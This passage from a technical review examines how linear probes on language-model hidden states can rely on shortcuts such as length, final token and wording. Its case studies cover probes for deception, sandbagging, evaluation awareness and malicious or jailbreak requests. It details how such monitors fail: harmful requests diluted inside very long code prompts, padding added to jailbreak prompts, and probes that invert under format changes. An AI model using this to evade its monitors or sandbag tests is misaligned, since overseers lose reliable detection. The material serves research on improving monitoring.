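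Results are similar for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports a baseline using TF-IDF, which counts the words in a text and gives less weight to those that are common across texts. The baseline's AUC on Llama-3.1-8B's responses was 0.88 for factual questions and 0.84 for matters of opinion. On Gemma-3-12B's responses, it was 0.97 and 0.91. Probes on hidden states had AUCs 0.03 to 0.08 higher for Llama and only 0.01 to 0.03 higher for Gemma.

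A high score from word counts is harder to interpret than one from length or final tokens, because wording can be part of the concept being probed, as with part of speech. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), TF-IDF had an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 on toxicity and on jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules). It did worse on sentiment, where meaning depends on combinations such as "not bad". A toxicity probe can legitimately respond to slurs, but its success is then poor evidence that the model represents anything beyond vocabulary.

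The predictive power of length varies more. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) describes a probe that predicts from the prompt whether a model's code will pass its tests. Prompt length alone predicted this with an AUC of 0.657, and more flexible classifiers given only length did no better. The probe had an AUC of about 0.88, which fell by only 0.04 after a regression removed length from the hidden states.

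The task in *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) was to tell plausible claims about research methods from specious ones in three subject areas. Length alone predicted the label with an AUC of 0.81 overall, but 0.49 in one area and 0.94 in another, because the templates for the claims differed in length. The overall figure describes neither area well, so an audit needs to cover each dataset separately.

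### Where simple text features fall short

In some datasets, the probe does much better than the text baseline. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*, Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026) probed four models for the difficulty of exam-style questions. The dataset had 188 questions for each of the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, an educational scheme that runs from "remember" to "create". Linear probes on the final token reached about 90% accuracy, compared with 73% for TF-IDF, 62% for sentence embeddings (vectors that summarise a sentence's meaning) and 16.7% for chance.

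The probe must therefore use something that these two baselines miss. It probably uses wording as well. Raimondi and Gabbrielli attribute the probes' success at the first layers to vocabulary, since questions at each level tend to use verbs typical of that level, such as "define" or "design". They also found that probes confused "apply" with "create", which are far apart in the taxonomy, and suggest that this is because both use imperative phrasing.

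The evidence on length is weaker. The difference in length between the levels was not significant, but the p-value was 0.053, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. A classifier trained only on length would have shown directly how well length predicts the level. The final token also needs a separate check, because commands tend to end in a full stop and questions in a question mark. TF-IDF can easily miss this difference because the widely used scikit-learn implementation ignores punctuation by default.

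Some of the gap may also come from the amount of training data. A TF-IDF classifier has to learn how each word relates to the label from the labelled examples, while a probe starts from hidden states that already encode which words are similar. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, the AUROC of TF-IDF on toxicity rose from 0.836 with 500 labels to 0.904 with about 5,000. In principle, a good enough text classifier could match any probe, because the hidden state is computed from the text. A gap shows only that the probe captured more information about the label than the classifier using simple features did.

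Another way to look for shortcuts is to trace a probe's evidence back to individual words, as Popovič and Färber (2026) did in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*. They trained probes on five examples per relation to classify which of 16 relations, such as "part of" or "crosses", held between two names. The probes used the output of individual attention heads just before the model wrote the second name. F1, which combines precision and recall, was between 67% and 72%, depending on the model.

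Each head's output is a weighted sum over earlier tokens, so the score of a linear probe splits into contributions from those tokens:

evidence from token j = Σ_m w_m x_m(j)

Here x_m(j) is the part of feature m that came from token j, and w_m is the feature's weight for the predicted relation minus a weighted average of its weights for the other relations. Popovič and Färber compared this evidence with TF-IDF scores of how characteristic each token was of the predicted relation in the training examples.

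The two were only weakly related, with an average rank correlation of 0.095 to 0.115. Only 5.3% to 7.7% of the probes' errors met both criteria for a lexical shortcut, a rank correlation of at least 0.30 and at least half of the positive evidence on characteristic tokens. Popovič and Färber conclude that such words contribute to the probes' decisions but do not primarily drive them.

Wording may matter more than the error figures suggest. Almost half of the positive evidence fell on characteristic tokens, such as "bridge", which often occurs in sentences about something that crosses a river but does not itself state that relation. Precision was also higher for relations whose examples used similar words. Finally, counting only errors can miss a shortcut that produces correct answers.

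With five examples, the attribution method gives only a rough idea of which words are characteristic, which weakens any correlation. A head also reads the hidden state at a token, which can carry information from earlier words, so evidence that seems to come from "river" may come from "crosses" before it.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) also supports the case for probes. A classifier using word statistics, trained on the project's synthetic data, did significantly worse than the probe on the evaluation datasets. That probe combined information from all tokens, so the result does not directly apply to probes that read only one.

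### Opportunity and use

Like a decoding study, an audit can show that a probe could have used a confound, but not that it did. If a baseline scores 0.97 and a probe scores 0.98, the probe may rely entirely on the same cue as the baseline, or it may detect the concept without using that cue.

Researchers met this problem earlier in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. In a popular dataset, a model that saw only the hypothesis could often guess the answer, and many people concluded that models trained on the dataset did not really use the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested that conclusion in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. Their hypothesis-only model was right 70% of the time, and their full model, which also saw the premise, was right 91% of the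 time.

Srikanth and Rudinger then took examples that a simple model had answered correctly and rewrote the premise so that the answer changed. For the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert," they moved the girl in the premise from a green field to the Sahara. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would have kept its old answer. Across this task and a related one, they tested eight kinds of change. The full model gave the new answer 75% to 90% of the time on seven of them, and 42% of the time when the answer changed from "leaves open" to "implies". They call baselines like the simple model "agnostic warning signs". However, their full model was a fine-tuned network, and a linear probe trained on a few hundred examples may be more likely to rely on the cue.

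A dataset can still contain cues when a baseline scores at chance, because a cue may involve several parts of the input at once. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) looked at examples that hypothesis-only models got wrong, which researchers had considered hard. Adding a single word from the premise was enough to solve 15% of them. Similarly, the final token and the length can predict the label together even if neither predicts it alone.

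To find out whether a probe uses a cue, researchers have to break the link between the cue and the label, for example with a two-by-two experiment that varies format and content separately. Wang and colleagues did this by having GPT-4o turn malicious requests into harmless ones with the same grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original requests still classified 63% to 92% of the harmless versions as malicious. When GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless versions to remove the typical phrasing, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly. These probes had therefore relied on the kind of wording cues that made word counts predictive. The model's hidden states may still distinguish bombs from bread, but the probes could fit the training data largely without using that difference.

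## Evidence from transfer tests: what happens when format, wording or length changes

A transfer test takes a probe trained on data from one source and scores it, without further training, on data from another. In several such tests, probes with near-perfect scores on the first source did worse than chance on the second.

### Why a shortcut passes a held-out test

Researchers normally set aside part of a dataset for testing. This exposes a probe that memorised its training examples, but not one that learned a shortcut, because the held-out examples contain the same shortcut.

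As a simple model, let c be +1 for a deceptive text and −1 for an honest one, and let z be +1 for a long text and −1 for a short one. Suppose that the probe's score is

score = a·c + b·z

If half of the texts are deceptive and half are long, the average score of the deceptive texts exceeds that of the honest ones by

gap = 2(a + b·r)

where r is the correlation between deception and length. Take a = 1 and b = 3, a probe that relies mostly on length. At r = 0.9 the gap is 7.4, and it is the same on held-out texts from that source. In new data where length is unrelated to deception, the gap shrinks to 2. At r = −0.5 it is −1, so honest texts now score higher on average.

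For example, suppose the deceptive texts in the training data were longer, and the new data contain these two statements:

```
deceptive    I was at home.                                       5 tokens
honest       I was at the office until nine, then drove home.    12 tokens
```

A probe that relies on length gives the honest statement the higher deception score. If every pair in the new data is like this one, the probe's AUROC is 0, far below chance. Reversing the sign of the score would raise the AUROC to 1, but the researcher needs labelled examples from the new source to know this.

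Accuracy can also fall sharply while AUROC stays the same. If every text in the new source is longer by the same amount, all the scores may rise together. The ranking is then unchanged, but a threshold chosen on the old data marks nearly everything as deceptive.

### A label that flips with each move

An early, clear reversal of a probing result comes from Othello-GPT, a small model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. It reads each move as one token. Its creators found that non-linear probes could recover which squares were black, white or empty, but linear probes did poorly.

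Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, traced the problem to the labels. The model plays both sides, and its hidden states represent whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, not whether it is black. Let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let p be +1 when it is black's turn and −1 when it is white's. The model represents the product

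m = c·p

On black's turns, the black pieces belong to the player to move, so a probe trained to detect colour learns the direction that encodes whether a piece belongs to that player. On white's turns, the same direction gives the opposite colour. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda trained separate probes for the two players' turns and found that they were nearly negatives of each other. A probe trained on one player's turns worked fairly well on the other's once its output was flipped.

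A linear probe trained on all turns receives contradictory evidence. Nanda and colleagues found that its accuracy peaked at 75.0% with the labels black, white and empty, and at 99.6% with mine, yours and empty. The 75.0% is only slightly above what a probe would score by recognising every empty square and guessing the colour of the rest. About 47% of the squares are empty on average over a full game, so such a probe would be right about 73% of the time.

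*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same accuracies and notes that input length determines which side the model plays. Length therefore changes the meaning of the direction that the probe reads, but it is not a shortcut, since a probe cannot infer a disc's colour from whose turn it is. A reversal at a new read position thus does not prove that the probe used a shortcut, and the poor scores of the original linear probes did not mean that the model lacked a linear representation of the board.

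### Recognising a test or recognising a benchmark

The most direct test of format in language models concerns evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Noël's audit showed that word counts alone could separate the two kinds of prompt in a common dataset. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) tested a probe while varying format and context separately.

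The design covers every combination of two contexts (evaluation and ordinary use) and two formats (benchmark and casual). The benchmark questions came from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, which test knowledge, science and arithmetic. The casual evaluation prompts were opening lines from MuTual, a dataset of dialogues for testing reasoning. Ordinary requests came from ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations. The language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrote some of these requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems.

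Devbunova trained two kinds of logistic regression probe at the last token of each prompt in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The standard probe's training data contained only benchmark questions and casual user requests, so format and context were perfectly correlated. The paired probe's training data contained all four groups. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24.

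| Prompts | Intended context | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from MuTual | Evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests | Ordinary use | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests in benchmark format | Ordinary use | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's classifications followed the format in all four groups. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the user requests in an academic tone without the benchmark layout, the probe classified almost none of them as evaluation, so it was not simply responding to formal language. Devbunova concludes that standard probes mainly detect the structure of benchmarks, and that the paired probe learned the underlying context.

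The evidence for the standard probe is strong, but it doesn't show which part of the format mattered. Length is one candidate. The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters and the user requests 113, so Devbunova used histogram matching on length. Devbunova divided the benchmark questions into 30 bins by length and sampled the same number of user requests from each bin, which gave 1,076 prompts per class.

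However, the read position depends on the number of tokens, which character counts only roughly predict. Option letters, digits and line breaks can produce more tokens per character than ordinary prose. A prompt of 248 characters has about 55 tokens at 4.5 characters per token, but about 71 at 3.5. The matching also covered only the standard probe's two training groups. The rewritten requests were slightly longer than the benchmark questions, and the MuTual lines were shorter. Length could therefore have contributed to the result, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. Lengths vary widely within each class, so the classes' token counts should overlap too much to produce the near-perfect separation in the table.

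The final token is a more serious possible confound. Devbunova describes reading the last token but doesn't mention a chat template or other fixed ending, so that token probably varied between prompts. A multiple-choice question ends inside its last option, whereas a user request can end in a question mark, a full stop or no punctuation. The probe may have responded to the whole layout or mainly to how the prompt ended.

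One of the paper's checks illustrates the ambiguity. Some rewritten requests contained unwanted answers, for example in a field labelled "Answer:". Removing the answers raised the share that the standard probe classified as evaluation from 55–70% to 94–95%. Devbunova's explanation is that the answers had masked the format. But such a field would normally come at the end, so removing it also changes which token the probe reads.

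The paired probe's 7.2% is harder to interpret because each group has its own source, and the test prompts came from the same sources as the training prompts. The probe could have learned to recognise MuTual lines as evaluation and DeepSeek's rewrites as ordinary use. A linear probe can do this if the four groups form tight clusters whose centres do not lie in a single plane, because some linear boundary then separates the groups under any assignment of labels, including a random one.

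The perfect score on MuTual makes this explanation more plausible, because an opening line of dialogue without the rest of the test item gives little sign that anyone is being tested. Devbunova calls these lines an approximation of a conversational evaluation.

*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) recommends reporting how accurately a probe predicts the source dataset alongside how accurately it predicts the label. If the two accuracies are equal, the probe may be detecting the source. In that paper, the types of reasoning came from different datasets, and one dataset offered two answer choices while the others offered four. For the paired probe, a better test would use conversational evaluations and rewritten requests from sources that are not in its training data.

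Format also misleads models when they are asked to classify prompts directly. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked models to classify the prompts in Devbunova's dataset. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an AUROC of 0.644 on ordinary chat transcripts but 0.491 on this dataset, and Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508. Nayan and colleagues also report that probes kept an AUROC above 0.98 under rewrites that pushed the models' own answers below chance. The probes may have detected a robust representation of context, or a cue that the rewrites left intact.

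### One template, opposite effects on two probes

Whether a change of format helps or hurts a probe can depend on which tokens the probe reads. In 2026, a researcher trained deception probes on role-playing dialogues and tested them on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. The texts came from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. The researcher ran them through five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, though Apollo's much larger model had written them.

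Probes tested on held-out examples from their own dataset had an average AUROC between 0.88 and 0.91, depending on the model. Probes trained on role-playing data scored between 0.157 and 0.273 on sandbagging data, so they usually ranked honest responses as more deceptive than deceptive ones. The role-playing data was free dialogue and the sandbagging data was multiple-choice responses, so the change in format was a plausible cause of the failure.

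To test this, the researcher replaced each sandbagging response with "After considering the question, my answer is", followed by the response's original answer. The main test used 912 responses and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. One probe used hidden states averaged over the whole response, and a separately trained probe used the average over the last four tokens.

| Tokens averaged | AUROC, original responses | AUROC, fixed template | Change |
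|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The two changes differ by 0.400, with a 95% interval from 0.350 to 0.448. The difference fell only to 0.395 when the researcher later corrected an error in how the code had split some training dialogues.

The template gave all the responses the same wording except for the answer, so any remaining difference in score must come from the answer or from the prompt, which the hidden states can still reflect. Both AUROCs are below 0.5 with the template, so something in the prompts or answers still reverses the ranking. One possible cause is the source of the question, which predicted the label on its own with an AUC of 0.946. The opposite changes also appeared within each source, but some of these groups were small, with only 21 deceptive examples in one and 29 honest examples in another.

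The researcher does not claim that formatting caused the original reversal. The template also removed the reasoning that had justified the sandbagging label, and it changed the length of the response and the position of the answer. Removing only the formatting tags had not meaningfully improved transfer in earlier tests. The four-token window came from exploratory work on another Llama model, and the template had almost no effect on the whole-response probe in Gemma-2-9B. A probe at the final token alone could also behave differently from the four-token probe.

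### Trigger words and unfamiliar prompts

Wang and colleagues tested their probes for malicious requests on unmodified prompts from other datasets, as well as on their rewritten prompts. Each probe was trained to separate Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, from one of two datasets of malicious requests. The new prompts came from Dolly, another set of ordinary instructions, and from two more datasets of malicious requests, HarmBench and AdvBench. The table gives the accuracy for two of the seven models.

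| Model | Malicious training data | Same source | Dolly | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.2% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 85.6% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.6% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

Each new dataset contains only one class, so a probe that labeled every prompt harmless would score 100% on Dolly and 0% on the other two. Comparing the columns helps distinguish a poorly placed threshold from a failure to rank malicious prompts above harmless ones. The first probe in the table flagged 14% of the harmless Dolly prompts and 42% of the malicious AdvBench prompts, so it still carried some information about malice. The last probe flagged 5.4% of the harmless prompts and at most 0.5% of the malicious ones,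 so at that threshold it did worse than flagging prompts at random.

At the first layer, probes trained on Alpaca and BeaverTailsEval were already 94% to 98% accurate on held-out data from those sources, but only 23% to 33% accurate on AdvBench. Wang and colleagues describe this layer as "after embedding". If they mean the embedding itself, the probes must have separated the sources by the last token's identity. Earlier words could also have contributed if one layer of attention had already run.

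The probes also reacted to individual words. They flagged 40% to 80% of the prompts in XSTest, a set of harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary, such as "How to kill a Python process". Tsatsos found a lower rate of 29% to 42% on harmless prompts that sound harmful. Tsatsos's probes clearly beat word-based classifiers on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, but lost much of that advantage on an independent set. A decision threshold chosen on one dataset also failed to carry over to another.

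When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were malicious, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time on each of four datasets. The probes therefore failed to use an ability that the models had. But the same information may not have been available at the token the probes read, because asking a model to judge a prompt may cause it to compute something it otherwise would not.

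Smaller changes of wording can also matter. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), switching to a minimal prompt lowered the AUROC of one group of probes by 8.1 points, while probes transferred from one model to another lost only about 1.1 points on the same task. The paper suggests that the strongest single-model probes use predictive but brittle features, and that these features had already stopped helping the transferred probes.

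### Misleading wording with the final token fixed

A probe that loses much of its accuracy when the wording is misleading can still be detecting more than the wording. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) probed four models for what a user's request would require. Three yes-or-no labels recorded whether each request needs outside information, needs calculation or other processing, and changes something in the world, such as by making a booking. The probes read the final token of the chat template, which is the same for every request, so the token's identity could not reveal the labels.

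The main test had 920 requests, some from topics or benchmarks absent from the training data. A separate set of 220 requests contained wording that suggested a wrong label. One mentioned a report titled "Current Stock", which sounds like something to look up, but the request already included the number it asked for. GPT-5 wrote the candidate requests, and Claude Sonnet 5 independently labelled them and screened out ambiguous ones.

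| Classifier | All three labels correct, main test | All three labels correct, misleading requests |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Llama-3.1-8B | 94.02% | 60.45% |
| Word counts | 83.26% | 38.64% |
| Sentence embeddings | 84.13% | 37.27% |

The probe's accuracy fell by 34 percentage points on the misleading requests, which suggests that it had relied partly on cues that those requests reversed. Its lead over word counts still grew from 11 points to 22. Some of that lead follows from the design, because the requests were meant to mislead a reader who relies on individual words. The other three models gave similar results, with probe accuracies of 58% to 62% on the misleading requests.

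On requests designed to mislead about a particular label, the probe's accuracy fell from about 97% on the main test to 73% for outside information and 67% for processing, but it still reached 97% for changes in the world. The labelling rules may explain the difference, because they defined changes in the world by the request's explicit verbs. "Find a hotel" does not count as a change, even if the user means to book one. A probe that responds to verbs such as "book" is therefore detecting the concept as Choo and colleagues defined it rather than taking a shortcut.

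The misleading set is small, and language models wrote and screened it. Choo and colleagues describe it as a targeted stress test and note that some sources in their training data are associated with particular labels.

### From short inputs to long ones

The largest test of length comes from Google DeepMind. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The short attack prompts had fewer than 10,000 tokens. To make long ones, the researchers placed harmful requests before, after or among the contents of several code repositories, using a process that produced prompts of up to about a million tokens.

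These probes combined information from many tokens instead of reading one. The simplest averaged a linear score over the whole prompt, while attention probes learned how much weight to give each token. All but one of the probes below were trained only on shorter prompts.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
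| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Attention, highest average over any 10 tokens | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention, highest single-token scores | 8.35% | 0.0% | 43.97% |

Dilution can explain the failure of the averaging probe. Suppose that a harmful request has 200 tokens with an average score of +4, and that ordinary code averages −1 per token. Alone, the request scores +4. With 900,000 tokens of code around it, the average is

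(200 × 4 − 900,000 × 1) / 900,200 ≈ −0.999

which is almost exactly the score of harmless code. Taking the highest single-token scores avoids dilution but creates the opposite problem, because a longer prompt gives more chances for some harmless token to score highly. The highest average over a short window worked much better in both respects. Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it made training 22 times as expensive.

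A last-token probe reads only the final token, so it avoids the dilution caused by averaging over the prompt. It depends on attention carrying enough information about the request to that token, possibly across hundreds of thousands of tokens of code. Kramár and colleagues did not test such a probe in their main comparison, so their figures cannot show whether it would do better.

The test also changes more than length, because the long prompts contain large amounts of code and the request can be far from the end. Long prompts were harder even for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small language model that classified the prompts without a probe. It missed 11% of the short attacks and 55% of the long ones. To isolate the effect of length, a researcher would have to vary the amount of surrounding text while keeping its type and the position of the request the same.

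### Other reasons for failed transfer

A difference in format does not always explain why a probe transfers poorly between datasets. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested probes on medical exam questions. Probes trained on MedQA, which describes patients in long vignettes, transferred poorly to the terse questions of MedMCQA, and vice versa. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rewrite 100 MedMCQA questions as vignettes, with the answers unchanged, had at most a minor effect on the probe's score.

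Transfer to a third dataset was also evidence against format as the explanation, because the MedQA probes did best there on subjects with short questions, which looked least like their training data. With only 100 rewritten questions, however, the study could not rule out a modest effect of format. The choice of layer can also exaggerate this effect. When the best layer was chosen separately for each dataset, the AUROC was 0.503 for the original questions and 0.589 for the rewritten ones. But the layer chosen for the originals was a shallow one where the probe was close to chance, so the main analysis used the same layer for both.

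A format change that lowers a probe's score may have altered several things at once. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), frozen probes on randomly initialised networks were 20.6% to 28.9% accurate on new text with numbered sentences, and 11.1% to 12.2% accurate on the same text without the numbers. Removing them also shortened the input and moved the remaining tokens closer to the read position, so the drop could come from the missing numbers, the new positions or both.

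A score can also fall because the new data contain less information about the label. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) shows this with small transformers trained to combine the results of simulated studies, a task for which the best possible prediction is known. When the data shifted, the probe's R² for one quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the highest R² that any method could achieve from the full input also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. After subtracting what simple inputs could predict, the probe recovered 78% of the available improvement before the shift and 82% after it, so the lower score did not mean that the model's representation had become worse.

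## Controls built into the inputs: fixed suffixes, matched lengths and aligned positions

Researchers can remove some confounds before they extract any hidden states, by changing which inputs they use or how those inputs begin and end. These controls prevent the probe from learning a shortcut, whereas a transfer test reveals the shortcut after training. Each control removes some confounds but leaves others, and several also change the hidden states researchers want to study.

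### Fixed suffixes

To keep a probe from using the identity of the token it reads, a researcher can end every training and test input with the same suffix tokens and read the last one. Many chat templates already provide such a suffix. Checking the token IDs afterwards can reveal whether the tokenizer has merged the end of a text with the start of the suffix.

With a fixed suffix, the read token's own embedding adds the same amount to a linear probe's score for every input, so it cannot separate the classes. Length is unaffected. If a text has T tokens and the suffix has s, the read position is

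p_read = T + s − 1

and adding the constant s leaves the correlation between position and label exactly as it was.

Attention still carries information about earlier text into the suffix, including the word or punctuation mark just before it. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) measured this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the end-of-turn token, which the chat template puts after every user message. Changing a final question mark to a full stop rotated the hidden state at the punctuation mark by 24.7° and the state at the end-of-turn token by 7.9°. Changing it to a slash rotated the two states by 59.9° and 26.4°. The states of two different prompts were 34.6° apart on average. If deceptive prompts tend to end in a question mark, a probe may therefore be able to detect the question mark even at a fixed token.

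The influence of a single token fades with distance. When David and colleagues put a typo in the middle of a text, the rotation fell below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens. A suffix of at least ten tokens should therefore weaken the influence of the text's final token much more than a single closing token does. A linear probe may still detect any influence that remains, because it can use a small difference if it is consistent.

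Chat templates also make it risky to choose the read token by counting back from the end. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) notes that the template text introducing the model's reply is several tokens long in Llama and shorter in Gemma, so the third token from the end is a different kind of token in each. Locating a particular template token avoids this.

### What a suffix does to the probe

David and colleagues also trained probes to detect malicious requests, with and without a generic suffix of about 30 tokens. At a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts, the suffix raised detection from 97.4% to 99.26%. On datasets left out of training, accuracy rose from 77.5% to 81.5%. Both probes read a fixed token, so variation in that token's identity cannot explain the improvement. The read token's distance from the end of the message is a more likely reason. When the researchers added several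 common typing errors, most of them near the end, detection fell by 12.0 percentage points without the suffix and by 0.6 with it.

The wording of the suffix matters too. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, compared suffixes of controlled length on three models, always testing the probe on a dataset not used to train it. The table gives the average change in AUC, in points out of 100, over nine datasets of malicious prompts.

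| Suffix | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated fact about the ocean | −0.14 | +0.07 | +1.29 |
| Request to read the message carefully | −0.44 | +0.76 | +0.61 |
| Instruction to classify the input by length | −1.56 | +1.22 | +3.09 |
| Instruction to classify it as A or B | +3.61 | +1.18 | +2.71 |
| Instruction to classify it as malicious or benign | +3.82 | +0.59 | +3.23 |

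On Llama and Gemma, the meaningless labels A and B helped about as much as the real ones. David and Fomin conclude that the improvement comes from asking for a classification, not from naming the concept. The improvement is useful for a monitor, but it complicates claims about what the model represents, because a probe applied after such an instruction may detect something the model computes only in response to it.

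Neutral suffixes preserve more of the original task, but their effects are hard to predict. On Llama, the request to read carefully raised the AUC from about 80 to more than 88 on two datasets and lowered it from 82.8 to 63.4 on another. On average, it reduced detection at the 1% threshold by 9.1 points. In the earlier study, the generic suffix increased detection at that threshold by 8.4 points on unseen datasets. The studies used different suffixes and datasets, and either difference could explain the discrepancy.

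Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, found that probes on a version of GPT-4o were clearly more accurate when the input included a question about the concept, such as whether the passage contained violence. However, adding the question also made every input end in the same question and the same marker for the model's reply. Some of the inputs without it were fragments of conversations that could stop in the middle of a message, so the token the probe read could vary. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the fixed ending.

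A suffix can also change the direction that a probe learns. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained truth probes on bare statements and on the same statements placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". For simple facts, the two sets of probes were nearly orthogonal in many layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Probes trained on the bare statements also did much worse on the longer format in some layers.

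The bare statements ended in a full stop and the longer prompts in a colon, so Poulis and colleagues tested whether the final token caused the shift in direction. Ending the longer prompts with "Answer." gave nearly the same direction as "Answer:", especially in later layers. Dropping the word "Answer" brought the direction close to that for bare statements, even though the question was still there, so the shift depended on the cue after the statement. The direction also shifted, though less, when the meaningless phrase "Green table running bright." replaced the opening question.

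Long suffixes can also make a last-token probe perform worse. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), a last-token detector of harmful prompts on a Llama model had an F1 score of 86.3 with no extra text, 85.0 with 50 extra harmless tokens and 81.5 with 200. The test imitated an attack by adding the extra text only to jailbreak prompts. The detector had presumably not been fitted to such text, so the score of a probe trained with the suffix might fall less. Since most of a typo's effect disappears within ten tokens, there is little reason to use a suffix of hundreds.

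### Matching lengths

A researcher can control for length by pairing each positive example with a negative one that has the same number of tokens. The count should come from the model's own tokenizer and include any template. Both members of a pair then have the same read position, and a classifier that uses only length has an AUROC of 0.5.

*Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026) shows how much matching sentence lengths can change a comparison. It tested whether sentence embeddings encode how many separate propositions a sentence contains. Token count alone had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the number assigned by human annotators, higher than the correlations for two of the three probes. On pairs of sentences with equal length, token count cannot distinguish the sentences, and an older rule-based counter scored 0.416, below the chance level of 0.5. The probes still had a signal on these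 pairs, so they had detected something besides length.

Exact matching can discard nearly all the data. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) studied whether Qwen3-0.6B represents mathematical reasoning problems differently from questions that require recalling a fact. In the original datasets, token length alone classified the prompts with about 96.5% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.994. Strict pairwise matching left only 20 examples, too few to evaluate a probe with 1,024 weights.

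Nabi then pooled four datasets, which contained 97,477 examples after deduplication. Like Devbunova, Nabi matched the two classes by length histogram. Bins 10 tokens wide yielded 200 prompts per class. Length alone still predicted the class with 64.75% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.6645.

Wide bins leave length information behind because they ignore differences within a bin. If reasoning problems are longer overall, they tend to be near the top of each bin and recall questions near the bottom. The token counts in this example are invented:

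| Bin | Reasoning problems | Recall questions |
|---|---|---|
| 10–19 tokens | 15, 18 | 11, 16 |
| 20–29 tokens | 24, 28 | 21, 26 |

The histograms match, with two prompts of each kind in each bin. But the reasoning problem is longer in 10 of the 16 pairs, so length alone predicts the kind of prompt with an AUROC of 0.63.

More generally, let p_b be the share of each class that falls in bin b, and let A be the AUROC of length within a bin, assumed to be the same in every bin. Pairs from different bins cancel out, because each class is equally likely to be in the higher bin. What remains is

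AUROC = 0.5 + (A − 0.5) Σ_b p_b²

where Σ_b p_b² is the proportion of pairs that share a bin. In the example, A is 0.75 and the sum is 0.5, which gives 0.625.

The formula also limits how much length information can remain. With ten equally full bins, the AUROC cannot exceed 0.55, even if length separates the classes perfectly within each bin. Nabi's figure of 0.6645 would require a sum of at least 0.33, which is about what three equally full bins would give. If Nabi's length classifier gave longer prompts higher scores, either most prompts fell into a few bins or the classes were not exactly balanced within each bin. Devbunova's 30 bins would allow an AUROC of at most 0.52 if they were equally full, but they matched length in characters, not tokens.

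Length matching does not remove differences in wording. On Nabi's length-matched data, a TF-IDF classifier was 96% accurate, and the best probe was 99.75% accurate. All prompts used the same template, yet a direction computed from the class means separated the classes with an AUROC of about 0.99 in the first layer. Nabi suggests that early layers retain differences in vocabulary and format between the source datasets.

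For datasets of words or names in a fixed template, it is simpler to keep only items with the same number of tokens. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* when measuring how strongly different words affect a model's output. Rare words and famous names had larger effects, but tokenizers also tend to split such words into more pieces. The conclusions were the same when they used only two-token words. This restriction makes the sample less representative, since common words are often single tokens and very rare ones may have three or more.

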